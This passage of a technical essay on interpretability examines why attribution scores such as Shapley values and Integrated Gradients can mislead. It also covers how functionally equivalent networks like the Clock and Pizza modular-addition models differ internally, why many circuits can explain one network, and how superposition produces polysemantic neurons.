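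Integrated Gradients and marginal Shapley values meet the first two premises. Conditional Shapley values can violate linearity when inputs are correlated, since they may credit an input that the model ignores. The theorem still applies to them, because they equal the marginal values when there is only one input or the inputs are independent. The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, which isn't complete, but the gradient may give no information about the effect of larger changes to the input.

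How much we can learn from an input attribution depends largely on what we assume about the model class. If we know that a model is linear, we can recover each coefficient by dividing the input's marginal score by the difference between the input and its average, provided that difference isn't zero. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, knowing only a limit on how steep the model can be doesn't help.

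A worst-case theorem also doesn't establish how often the inference fails. For a partial answer, they studied the models $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, drawing $a$ from a standard normal distribution, and concluded that the score and the slope differ in sign between a quarter and half of the time. This holds for baselines that average 0 and satisfy their condition on the average of $X^n$. The proposition as printed omits the requirement that the baseline average 0, and without it the rate can be much lower, for example about 2 per cent with $n = 2$ and a single baseline of 0.8.

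### Recourse and spurious inputs in trained networks

Trained networks might behave more regularly than the theorem allows for, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on two practical tasks. One is recourse, which means finding a change that would improve a decision, for instance by working out whether an applicant should raise or lower some quantity. The other is identifying spurious inputs, which the model should ignore but uses, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

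They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images, and drew 20 test examples from each dataset. To find the right answers, they moved one input at a time up and down by up to 10 per cent of its range in the data and recorded the output at 20 points. For recourse, the right answer was whether the output averaged higher in the upper half of these points than in the lower half, and they guessed it from whether the input's attribution score exceeded a threshold. For spurious inputs, the right answer was whether the output varied more than it did in 80 per cent of comparable tests, and they guessed it from the score's absolute value. They then varied the thresholds to see whether any setting did better than chance.

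Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Three local methods did much better on some tabular tasks but failed on others: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the example) and LIME (which fits a linear formula to the outputs for randomly altered copies). On images, every method was near chance. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of all zeros than with one that set every input to its minimum.

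The tabular results are good evidence against reading Shapley values as advice about small changes. They aren't evidence that the Shapley values were wrong, because the tests concern small changes to one example, while Shapley values compare that example with a whole dataset. Testing small changes also favours the local methods. I would put less weight on the image results as evidence about heatmaps.

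The experimenters tested ten pixels per picture, one at a time. A single pixel rarely matters much to an image classifier, whereas a watermark covers many pixels at once.

### Querying the model directly

Anyone who wants to know what happens when an input changes can change it and run the model. Suppose the output can't change by more than $L$ per unit of input, and we want to detect any change of at least $\varepsilon$ as the input moves over an interval of length $\delta$ from its present value. If there is such a change, the output must differ from its present value along a stretch at least $\varepsilon/L$ long. A random query lands in that stretch with probability at least $\varepsilon/(L\delta)$, so the probability that $n$ queries all miss it is at most

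$$\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

There are no false alarms, because an output that never changes can't produce a difference. With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, eleven queries give a better than 90 per cent chance of detection.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind and extend it to several inputs that move together, though the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. They estimate about 20,000 queries for a watermark of ten pixels. The guarantee also depends on knowing $L$, because a model with no limit on its steepness could have a narrow spike that any finite set of queries would miss.

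Another approach still uses attribution but chooses endpoints that fit the question. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) starts from a person's current data and ends at a chosen alternative, such as an application the bank would accept. It splits each input's change into small steps, treats the steps as players in a cooperative game, and divides the resulting change in the model's output among the inputs. The scores therefore describe a change the applicant might make. Finding out whether half of that change would be enough still requires running the model on the half-changed application.

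### Irrelevant inputs with high scores

Whether a higher score means greater relevance depends on the definition of relevance. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a definition from logic. A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. It is minimal if no smaller set within it is sufficient. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant input also never belongs to a minimal set of inputs that could be changed to alter the prediction.

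Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a model with two binary inputs in which the scores and this definition conflict completely. Its outputs are:

| | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0$ | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 1 | 1 |

At $(1, 1)$ the output is 1. Fixing $x_1$ at 1 guarantees that output, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is irrelevant. The Shapley values here assume that all four input combinations are equally likely. The average output is 0.75 with nothing fixed, 1 with $x_1$ fixed at 1, 1.25 with $x_2$ fixed at 1, and 1 with both fixed. So $x_1$ adds 0.25 if it is fixed first and subtracts 0.25 if it is fixed second, which averages to a score of 0. $x_2$ adds 0.5 if it is fixed first and nothing if it is fixed second, so it scores 0.25 and receives the entire difference between the output and the average,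 even though it is irrelevant.

The same thing happens in classifiers. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example with four binary inputs. The output is 1 if $x_4 = 1$ and exactly one of the other three inputs is 0, and 0 otherwise. When all four inputs are 1, the output is 0. Fixing the first three at 1 guarantees this, whatever $x_4$ is, and no other minimal set of inputs does. But $x_4$ has the largest score, 0.17, while the others have −0.12 each. The score of $x_4$ is positive because $x_4 = 1$ makes an output of 1 more likely on average, even though changing $x_4$ here leaves the output at 0.

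They proved that such functions exist for any number of inputs from four upwards, but it is less clear how common they are. They also showed that at least $2^{2^{n-1}} - n - 3$ functions of $n$ binary inputs have the milder problem, in which an irrelevant input gets a nonzero score for some example. With four inputs that is 249 out of 65,536 functions, and the guaranteed share shrinks as $n$ grows. The true share may be much larger, but it is a share of all possible functions, not a measure of how often trained classifiers have the problem.

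### Different definitions, or a different value function

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that Shapley values can be zero for crucial inputs and largest for inputs that serve no purpose. This is its answer to the objection that attribution and relevance measure different things. It adds that earlier work justified Shapley values by claiming that an input with no influence on the prediction gets a score of 0.

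That claim is ambiguous. In the table above, $x_2$ has no influence when $x_1$ is 1 but a large influence when $x_1$ is 0. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes three ways an input can be irrelevant to a function: everywhere, in a neighbourhood of one example, or only in having zero slope at that example. The first implies the other two, but neither of them implies the first. The dummy axiom applies only to inputs that are irrelevant everywhere, so the counterexamples don't violate it. They do show that the scores can't be read as a ranking of what secures this particular prediction.

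Critics of the scores have also proposed a repair. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) blames the value function rather than the Shapley formula, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) adopts a replacement:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the prediction,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Adding an input can never make a sufficient set insufficient, so contributions can't cancel, and an input scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. In the two-input example, $x_1$ now scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0. In the four-input classifier, the first three inputs score 1/3 each and $x_4$ scores 0. The scores also no longer depend on which numbers represent the classes.

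*Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding relevance is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier, so no score that always respects relevance can have a fast general algorithm unless P = NP. For complex models, the tool nuSHAP therefore checks sufficiency only on a sample. It counts a set of features as sufficient if every sampled example that matches the input being explained on those features gets the same prediction. This test can be badly wrong with continuous inputs. If no one else in the sample has exactly the applicant's income, then income alone counts as sufficient, however little the model uses it.

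Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few inputs. They report essentially no correlation, but the average overlap ranges from 0.84 on the iris flower dataset to 0.00 on the MNIST handwritten digits dataset. We'd expect low overlap from tools with different value functions, and it doesn't establish which ranking is more useful.

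### What minimal sufficient subsets leave out

Sufficient sets can also mislead. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) compares them with Shapley values on simple sentiment models with hand-written rules. The paper uses a weaker kind of sufficiency, in which a set of words suffices if the model gives the same output with the other words blanked out.

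One model returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. For a review that calls a film both nice and very good, the output is 0.9 and the minimal sufficient subset is "very" and "good", the words in the rule that applied. The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". The value for "nice" is about three times the value for "very" because "nice" would determine the output if "good" were missing.

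Here the sufficient subset is closer to what the model did. Shapley values also don't show whether the model needs two words together or whether either word is enough. For a review containing only "good" and "nice", the values are 0.3 and 0.4, although "nice" alone is enough to produce the output of 0.7.

Another model adds up the sentiment towards different aspects of a beer. One review is positive about the appearance (+1) and smell (+0.6) and negative about the taste (−0.6), for a total of 1. The minimal sufficient subset is "amazing" and "appearance", which leaves out smell and taste even though the model counted both and they cancelled out. The Shapley values give weight to these words, but they score "smell" at 0.15 and "taste" at 0.03 although the model treats the two aspects alike. Someone who saw both explanations could work out more than from either one, but neither shows that the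 model adds up the sentiment towards each aspect.

### Unconnected pixels in a spiking network

Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, report a more basic failure of SHAP. They trained small networks of spiking neurons, which send all-or-nothing pulses, to recognise MNIST digits. The weights could only be 0 or 1, or in some networks −1, 0 or 1. A pixel whose weights to the hidden layer are all 0 can't affect the output, but on average 47 per cent of the pixels that SHAP marked as relevant (those whose scores passed a threshold in either direction) were unconnected in this way.

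This can't be a property of exact marginal Shapley values, which are 0 for any input that the model ignores. The conditional rule could give an unconnected pixel credit, because neighbouring pixels are correlated, but that credit wouldn't disappear as the number of samples grew. The figure of 47 per cent is in fact the mean of three results that fall steadily:

| Samples | Unconnected share of "relevant" pixels | Mean computation time |
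|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 57.45% | 4.7 seconds |
| 100,000 | 46.34% | 38.3 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 36.95% | 173.6 seconds |

Sampling error is therefore the most likely cause. The fall doesn't rule out that the value function also contributed, particularly as the paper specifies neither the SHAP algorithm nor the threshold. But SHAP software normally uses the marginal rule, and other work has found large approximation errors. When Huang and Marques-Silva compared SHAP's output with exact Shapley values, the numbers essentially never matched and the rankings almost never did.

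The sampling method matters more to this failure than SHAP's treatment of the model as a black box, which Kar and colleagues blame. With a random sample of sets, KernelSHAP can give an unconnected pixel a nonzero score by chance. If we instead sample orders, an unconnected pixel always contributes exactly 0, so its score is 0 after any number of samples. This requires only the model's outputs, as long as the model is deterministic and we fill in the other absent pixels identically before and after adding the pixel. Rerunning the comparison this way would separate sampling error from the effect of the value function.

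Their own method uses a logic solver to find minimal sufficient sets, which never contain unconnected pixels. But the sets are large, averaging 98 to 437 of the 784 pixels depending on the network, and even the faster version of the search took three minutes to an hour on average.

### When scores do support the inference

The argument about unconnected pixels also implies that a model uses any input with a nonzero exact marginal Shapley value, because changing that input changes the output for at least one mixture of values. To check whether a classifier uses a watermark, we can treat all the watermark's pixels as one input and calculate a single score. A score well beyond the sampling error is good evidence that the classifier responds to the watermark, though perhaps only in unrealistic mixtures. A score near zero doesn't show that the classifier ignores the watermark, because positive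 and negative contributions may have cancelled.

An input's contributions cannot cancel if the output never falls as that input rises and we use a single baseline in which the input has a different value. Its nonzero contributions then all have the same sign, so a Shapley value of zero means that every contribution is zero. In that case, switching the input between its baseline and present values has no effect on the output in any mixture of the example and the baseline.

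Exact zeros may be rare in practice. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) argues that trained models tend to use every available input to some degree. So an auditor will usually have to decide whether a small effect matters, and can measure that effect more directly by changing the input.

A model's outputs can depend statistically on an input that the model ignores. In the earlier example of two inputs that are always equal, $x_2$ has a marginal score of 0 if the model outputs $x_1$. If $x_2$ records a protected characteristic such as sex, the model's decisions still divide perfectly by sex, so it fails demographic parity, which requires decisions to be statistically independent of the protected characteristic. Raskutti and colleagues treat this independence as a statistical kind of irrelevance, distinct from irrelevance to the function.

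They also give conditions under which a statistical test can find the inputs that a function ignores. The outcome must be an exact function of the inputs, which is always true of the model's own logit. The function must be suitably smooth, and each input must still vary over a continuous range once we know all the others. An input is then independent of the logit, given the other inputs, exactly when the function ignores it across the data. An auditor with a log of inputs and logits could in principle test this without querying the model. However, the test would fail if a column were duplicated, because each copy would look irrelevant once we knew the other.

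## Networks that compute the same function in different ways

Exact Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and direct queries depend only on the function a classifier computes, so they can't distinguish two networks that compute the same function.

### Functional equivalence and implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if they give equal outputs for every input, even if they are built differently. An attribution method is implementation invariant if it always gives functionally equivalent networks identical scores.

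"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives two reasons for adopting implementation invariance as an axiom. First, an attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs, and that task is defined without reference to how the network is built. Second, a network often has more parameters than it needs, so many settings of the weights give the same function, and training may reach any of them depending on the random starting values. Scores that varied with these settings would reflect something unimportant about the model.

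Gradients satisfy the axiom because equal functions have equal slopes, and Integrated Gradients inherits the property. Shapley values satisfy it because the value function uses only outputs. DeepLIFT, the method on which DeepSHAP builds, violates it. The counterexample uses two networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

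These two networks compute the same function, and both return 1 at $(3, 1)$. With baseline $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same scores for $f$ but 2 and −1 for $g$. In $f$, the outer unit's input rises by 2 and its output by 1, which halves the credit for both inputs. In $g$, the outer unit's output rises by as much as its input, so the only reduction comes from the inner unit for $x_1$, which cuts that input's credit by a third.

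An invariant method returns identical scores for two equivalent networks even if they take different steps, so the scores can't be evidence of which steps a network takes. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they have not addressed the logic the network uses.

### Two networks for the larger of two numbers

Suppose the inputs are never negative, and consider

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad B = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

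Network A starts from $x_1$ and adds any amount by which $x_2$ exceeds it. Network B starts from $x_2$ and adds any amount by which $x_1$ exceeds it. Both compute $\max(x_1, x_2)$. At $(3, 1)$ they give these values:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | 3 | 1 |
| Comparison unit | 0 | 2 |
| Output | 3 | 3 |
| Output with the comparison unit set to 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Shapley values of $x_1$ and $x_2$, baseline $(0, 0)$ | 2.5 and 0.5 | 2.5 and 0.5 |

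Ablating A's comparison unit doesn't change the output here, while ablating B's lowers it from 3 to 1. The two networks have the same Shapley values for this and every other example, under any value function that replaces absent inputs with non-negative numbers. At $(1, 3)$ the ablation results are reversed, so A's comparison unit affects the output for some inputs, but not when $x_1$ is the larger number.

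A and B are equivalent only for non-negative inputs. At $(-1, 2)$, A returns 3 and B returns 2, so someone who could submit negative numbers could tell the two apart. That still wouldn't reveal which steps A uses, because other networks return the same output as A on every input but compute it differently.

A method that violates invariance may also fail to detect the steps of a network's computation. With baseline $(0, 0)$, DeepLIFT gives different scores for $f$ and $g$, but the same scores for A and B.

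It is easy to construct networks that compute the same function with different activations. In a network of two linear layers, $y = W_2 W_1 x$, replacing $W_1$ with $M W_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2 M^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $M$, multiplies the hidden activations by $M$ without changing the output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) finds that equivalent linear networks can differ in what a linear probe can decode from their activations and in how sensitive they are to noise. The choice among them can therefore matter to someone who plans to prune, compress or edit the network.

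### Clock and Pizza

Trained networks can also reach the same answers in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$. With $p = 59$, the task is to classify a pair of input tokens, $a$ and $b$, into one of 59 classes.

Many of these networks learn to represent the numbers as points on a circle:

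$$E_a = (\cos w_k a, \sin w_k a), \qquad w_k = 2\pi k / p,$$

where $k$ is a whole number that sets the spacing. Zhong and colleagues describe two algorithms that start from such points.

The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and others had found earlier, adds the two angles. On a clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. The sum, 390 degrees, is the same direction as 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock. Adding angles by trigonometric identities requires multiplying coordinates of $E_a$ by coordinates of $E_b$, which attention can do.

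The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points instead. On the clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15 degrees, which again gives 30 degrees when doubled. ReLU units can approximate this doubling because they can compute absolute values, and $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. But the midpoint of two opposite points is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. The pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) both have their midpoint there, although their sums are 8 and 10. Networks reduce such errors by adding up the results from several circles with different spacings. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8 per cent accuracy and three together gave 91.4 per cent.

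For each circle, the two algorithms give class $c$ these logits:

$$Q^{\text{Clock}}_{abc} = \cos w_k(a + b - c), \qquad Q^{\text{Pizza}}_{abc} = \left|\cos \tfrac{w_k(a - b)}{2}\right| \cos w_k(a + b - c).$$

The extra factor is the length of the midpoint vector. It lowers Pizza's confidence when $a$ and $b$ lie far apart on the circle.

Zhong and colleagues turned this difference into a diagnostic called distance irrelevance, which is computed from the logits alone. It measures how much the correct class's logit varies among input pairs with the same value of $a - b$, relative to its variation over all pairs. A low value suggests Pizza. A network with constant attention, which can't multiply its inputs in the attention layer, scored 0.17, and a standard transformer scored 0.85.

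The other main diagnostic, gradient symmetricity, compares the gradients of a logit with respect to $E_a$ and $E_b$. If the network uses only the sum of the two vectors, the gradients are equal, but multiplication generally makes them differ. The same two networks scored 99 per cent and 33 per cent. This diagnostic uses the first step inside the network, the vector learned for each number, but does not examine anything between those vectors and the logits.

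Methods that use only the function can't tell equivalent networks apart, but such diagnostics can distinguish the networks in the study because those networks aren't functionally equivalent. They choose the same class for nearly every pair, but their logits differ, and the diagnostics detect that difference. Two networks with identical logits would always have the same distance irrelevance, even if they computed those logits differently. For example, a network could run the Clock algorithm and then multiply each logit by the extra factor, and its logits would match Pizza's exactly. Zhong and colleagues define Pizza by its output pattern, not by the circuit that produces it.

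They also gathered evidence from inside the networks. They replaced the learned vectors with their projection onto one circle and ran the rest of the network, a procedure they call circle isolation. For the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula then explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the logits, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. With this procedure they could test the algorithm one circle at a time, but they still measured the result at the logits. The most direct evidence comes from another Pizza network, which has no attention layer and whose weights they traced in full. Almost every intermediate unit served a single circle. For one circle, they combined the weights of 44 units and recovered a close approximation to the angle-doubling function that the Pizza algorithm requires.

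Which algorithm arises depends partly on the attention rate, a number that blends constant attention (0) with ordinary learned attention (1). Low rates gave Pizza and high rates gave Clock, with a fairly sharp transition between them. The transition came at a higher rate in wider networks, perhaps because width strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention. However, the architecture alone doesn't determine the algorithm. After several attempts, training produced a very wide transformer with full attention that met both criteria for Pizza. Many networks fitted neither description, and only about a third of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles at all.

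### One abstract algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, reply that Clock, Pizza and simpler networks without attention all carry out a single, more abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact Chinese remainder theorem reconstructs a number from its remainders. If a number leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13, its remainder on division by 91 is 10. Each remainder narrows the candidates to an evenly spaced set, called a coset, and only one candidate belongs to both sets. This doesn't work for 59 because it is prime. Networks can do something similar with approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the learned circles. Each circle gives higher scores to candidates near the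 right answer and to some wrong ones, which differ between circles with different spacings.

In a simplified model with $m$ circles, candidate $c$ gets the score

$$h(c) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \cos \frac{2\pi f_\ell (c - a - b)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the modulus and $f_\ell$ sets the spacing of circle $\ell$. At the right answer every cosine is 1, so the score is $m$, and elsewhere some of the cosines fall short. McCracken and colleagues proved that if the spacings are random, a number of circles proportional to $\log n$ is enough to separate the right answer clearly with high probability. In trained networks of all three kinds, the number of spacings did grow roughly as the logarithm of $n$.

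McCracken and colleagues also replaced neurons with fitted sine waves, and the networks kept their accuracy across a wide range of training settings. In the later layers of transformers, the fit also needed waves that depend on $a + b$. This is good evidence for a shared strategy, but it doesn't refute the distinction between Clock and Pizza. They compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a graph that programmers can implement with different data structures, and allow that very different Clock or Pizza circuits could compute the same quantities.

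Much of the same group later made a stronger claim in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), arguing that the two architectures learn nearly the same representations and that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not occur in practice. They prove that the Clock can't occur if each neuron in the first layer after attention receives a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$. That assumption already excludes the products the Clock needs, so the argument depends on whether real neurons satisfy it.

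Their measurements suggest that most do. They examined a group of neurons that shared one spacing in the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two dimensions captured over 99 per cent of the variance in these neurons' inputs, and the points formed the filled disc that Pizza predicts rather than the ring that the Clock predicts. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the pairs $(a, b)$ that made neurons respond most strongly were also very similar in the two architectures.

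The networks still differ in some respects. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated the two older diagnostics, neither always separated the architectures, but the distributions of gradient symmetricity still differed strongly. They also found that a few neurons in the full-attention networks respond to a wave in $a + b$, which is what multiplication would add. The published Clock network therefore looks more like a Pizza with some multiplication than like a pure Clock. Whether that counts as a different algorithm depends on how detailed the description is meant to be.

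### Many explanations of one network

Anyone who can read the units inside A and B can tell the two networks apart. But looking inside a network raises the converse problem, that several explanations may fit it.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways. One is to test that at least one bit is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to test whether only the first bit is 1 or only the second is.

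There were two searches for explanations. The circuit-first search looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the neurons and connections, that still computed XOR perfectly when the rest of the network was removed. It then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate consistent with that neuron's activations. It found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 labellings each, or 45,543 explanations in all.

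The algorithm-first search started from an arrangement of gates and looked for neurons that could implement each gate. To test a match, the researchers changed a gate's value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the network's activations, and checked whether the algorithm and the network gave the same output. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 matches that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

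Larger networks had more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the count, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. Each of these forms a circuit for the full network when joined to all of the earlier layers, so the full network has at least 3,209 circuits.

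Many of these explanations don't contradict one another. If two circuits each compute XOR on their own, both are sufficient, and the network may contain a spare. The explanations conflict only if someone claims that the intact network uses one circuit and not the other to compute XOR. The circuit-first test can't support that claim, because it measures only a circuit's outputs after the rest of the network is deleted. The algorithm-first test is harder to dismiss, because two different algorithms pass it even though it intervenes on activations.

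Similar problems appear in language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task, using an automated method that deletes connections that have little effect on the output. They used rare words for some circuits and common words for others. The circuits looked different for words of different frequency, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. The differences therefore don't establish that the models process rare words in their own way. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

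Even repeated runs on words of the same frequency gave different circuits. The tests did detect a difference when Makou and colleagues trained small networks that used different parts for two rules, so the negative result isn't just a failure of the method. But that result doesn't cover differences between patterns within a single component, which is the level at which dictionary features operate. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that the alternative circuits it found by varying reasonable choices in the analysis were not interchangeable.

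Different sets of individual neurons can also have the same effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied questions that take two steps, such as one about *The Lion King* that requires identifying Simba to reach the answer, Scar. Copying the activations of 12 chosen neurons from the question about the first step often made the model prefer the intermediate answer to the final one. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Across three models, the full group changed the preference in 28 cases, and in 17 of those cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened more often when the model had been less sure of its answer, but Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the results.

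### When two interpretations count as the same

Some explanations that are counted as distinct may be the same explanation described differently. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) call a network an implementation of an interpretation if the interpretation correctly describes it at a chosen level of detail. They consider two interpretations equivalent if they have the same implementations.

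For example, networks A and B both implement the interpretation "take one number and add any excess of the other", but only A implements "take $x_1$ and add any excess of $x_2$". The two interpretations are therefore not equivalent, although both are true of A. Clock and Pizza could likewise share the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem as an interpretation and still differ under a more detailed one.

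Nobody can list every implementation of an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva developed Congruity, a test that compares two networks without interpreting either. They make variants of each network by altering components that don't contribute to the task, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. They then check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. Two sets of activations are similar to the extent that a linear formula can predict one from the other. The score is near 1 if this comparison can't distinguish the networks and near 0 if each network is always closer to its own variants.

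The researchers tried the test on transformers that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks from each. Networks from the same program scored high. Networks from different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with networks from counting programs. This is strong evidence that the test can work, because the researchers knew which program each network came from.

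On a task of completing a sentence with the right person's name, language models scored 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This matches earlier work that found different circuits in the two families. A few pairs from different families scored higher, and Sun and Toneva can't explain why.

The test still depends on an existing method to identify which components don't contribute, so an error in the circuit can carry over to the result. The definition also requires a limit on how an interpretation's variables may correspond to activations, because without one, finding a fit would give no information about the network. Sun and Toneva cite a result by Sutter and others that, under mild assumptions, an interpretation fits almost any network if we allow arbitrarily complicated correspondences.

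### Whether the explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or help people control it. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the same motions in different terms, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

The comparison suits cases where two explanations agree about every possible intervention, but explanations of a network often disagree about some. In the max example, someone who knows only that the network returns the larger number might believe that it works like A. They would then predict that removing the comparison unit has no effect at $(3, 1)$, and they would be wrong if the network were B. An experiment can settle such a disagreement, so there is no reason to accept both explanations.

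Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation, by choosing the sparsest circuits, still left more than one candidate. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different explanation. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, with a causal reason for any part it leaves out.

Whether a circuit needs to be unique depends on what someone wants to do with it. Someone who wants to change a network's answer needs only one group of neurons that changes it, even if other groups would also work. But guaranteeing that the network can no longer produce some output requires ruling out every circuit that could produce it. Deleting one sufficient circuit isn't enough, because another may produce the same output on its own.

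## How dictionary learning decomposes activations

Anyone who wants to describe a network's steps has to choose the units to describe them in. The obvious unit is the neuron, a single number in an activation, and Méloux and colleagues used neurons to explain their small XOR networks. In larger networks many neurons resist a simple description. *Zoom In*, a 2020 study of the image classifier InceptionV1, reports a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text. (Language models are classifiers too, with the possible next tokens as their classes.)

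Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it has several unrelated meanings. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each could stand for any of 25 connections. Dictionary learning looks for other directions in activation space that are easier to describe.

### Superposition

One explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property that the layer represents with its own direction. The activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength.

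A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, so with more features than that some directions must overlap. Take three unit directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The first number in the activation changes with all three features, so it behaves like a polysemantic neuron. If only feature 2 is active, at strength 1, the activation is $d_2$, and its dot product with $d_1$ is −0.5, even though feature 1 is inactive. This unwanted signal is called interference. A ReLU replaces the −0.5 with 0, so three features can share two dimensions without being confused with one another, as long as only one is active at a time.

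In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small ReLU networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks gave the two most important a dimension each and lost the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, they represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, they represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Ordinary training can therefore produce superposition, though Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far this generalises to real networks. The evidence from InceptionV1 is less controlled. One layer has a clean car detector, and the next spreads the car signal over neurons that mainly detect dogs.

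A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two features in a two-neuron layer have the directions $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$. Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by whether the directions overlap and whether some decoder can still read each feature.

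Training can also favour polysemantic neurons directly. Bricken and colleagues imagine one on-off neuron and four equally likely cases, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for the first case, the average loss is $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for the first two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so the polysemantic neuron is better. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work in which polysemantic neurons arose incidentally from noise or a training penalty.

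### The sparse autoencoder

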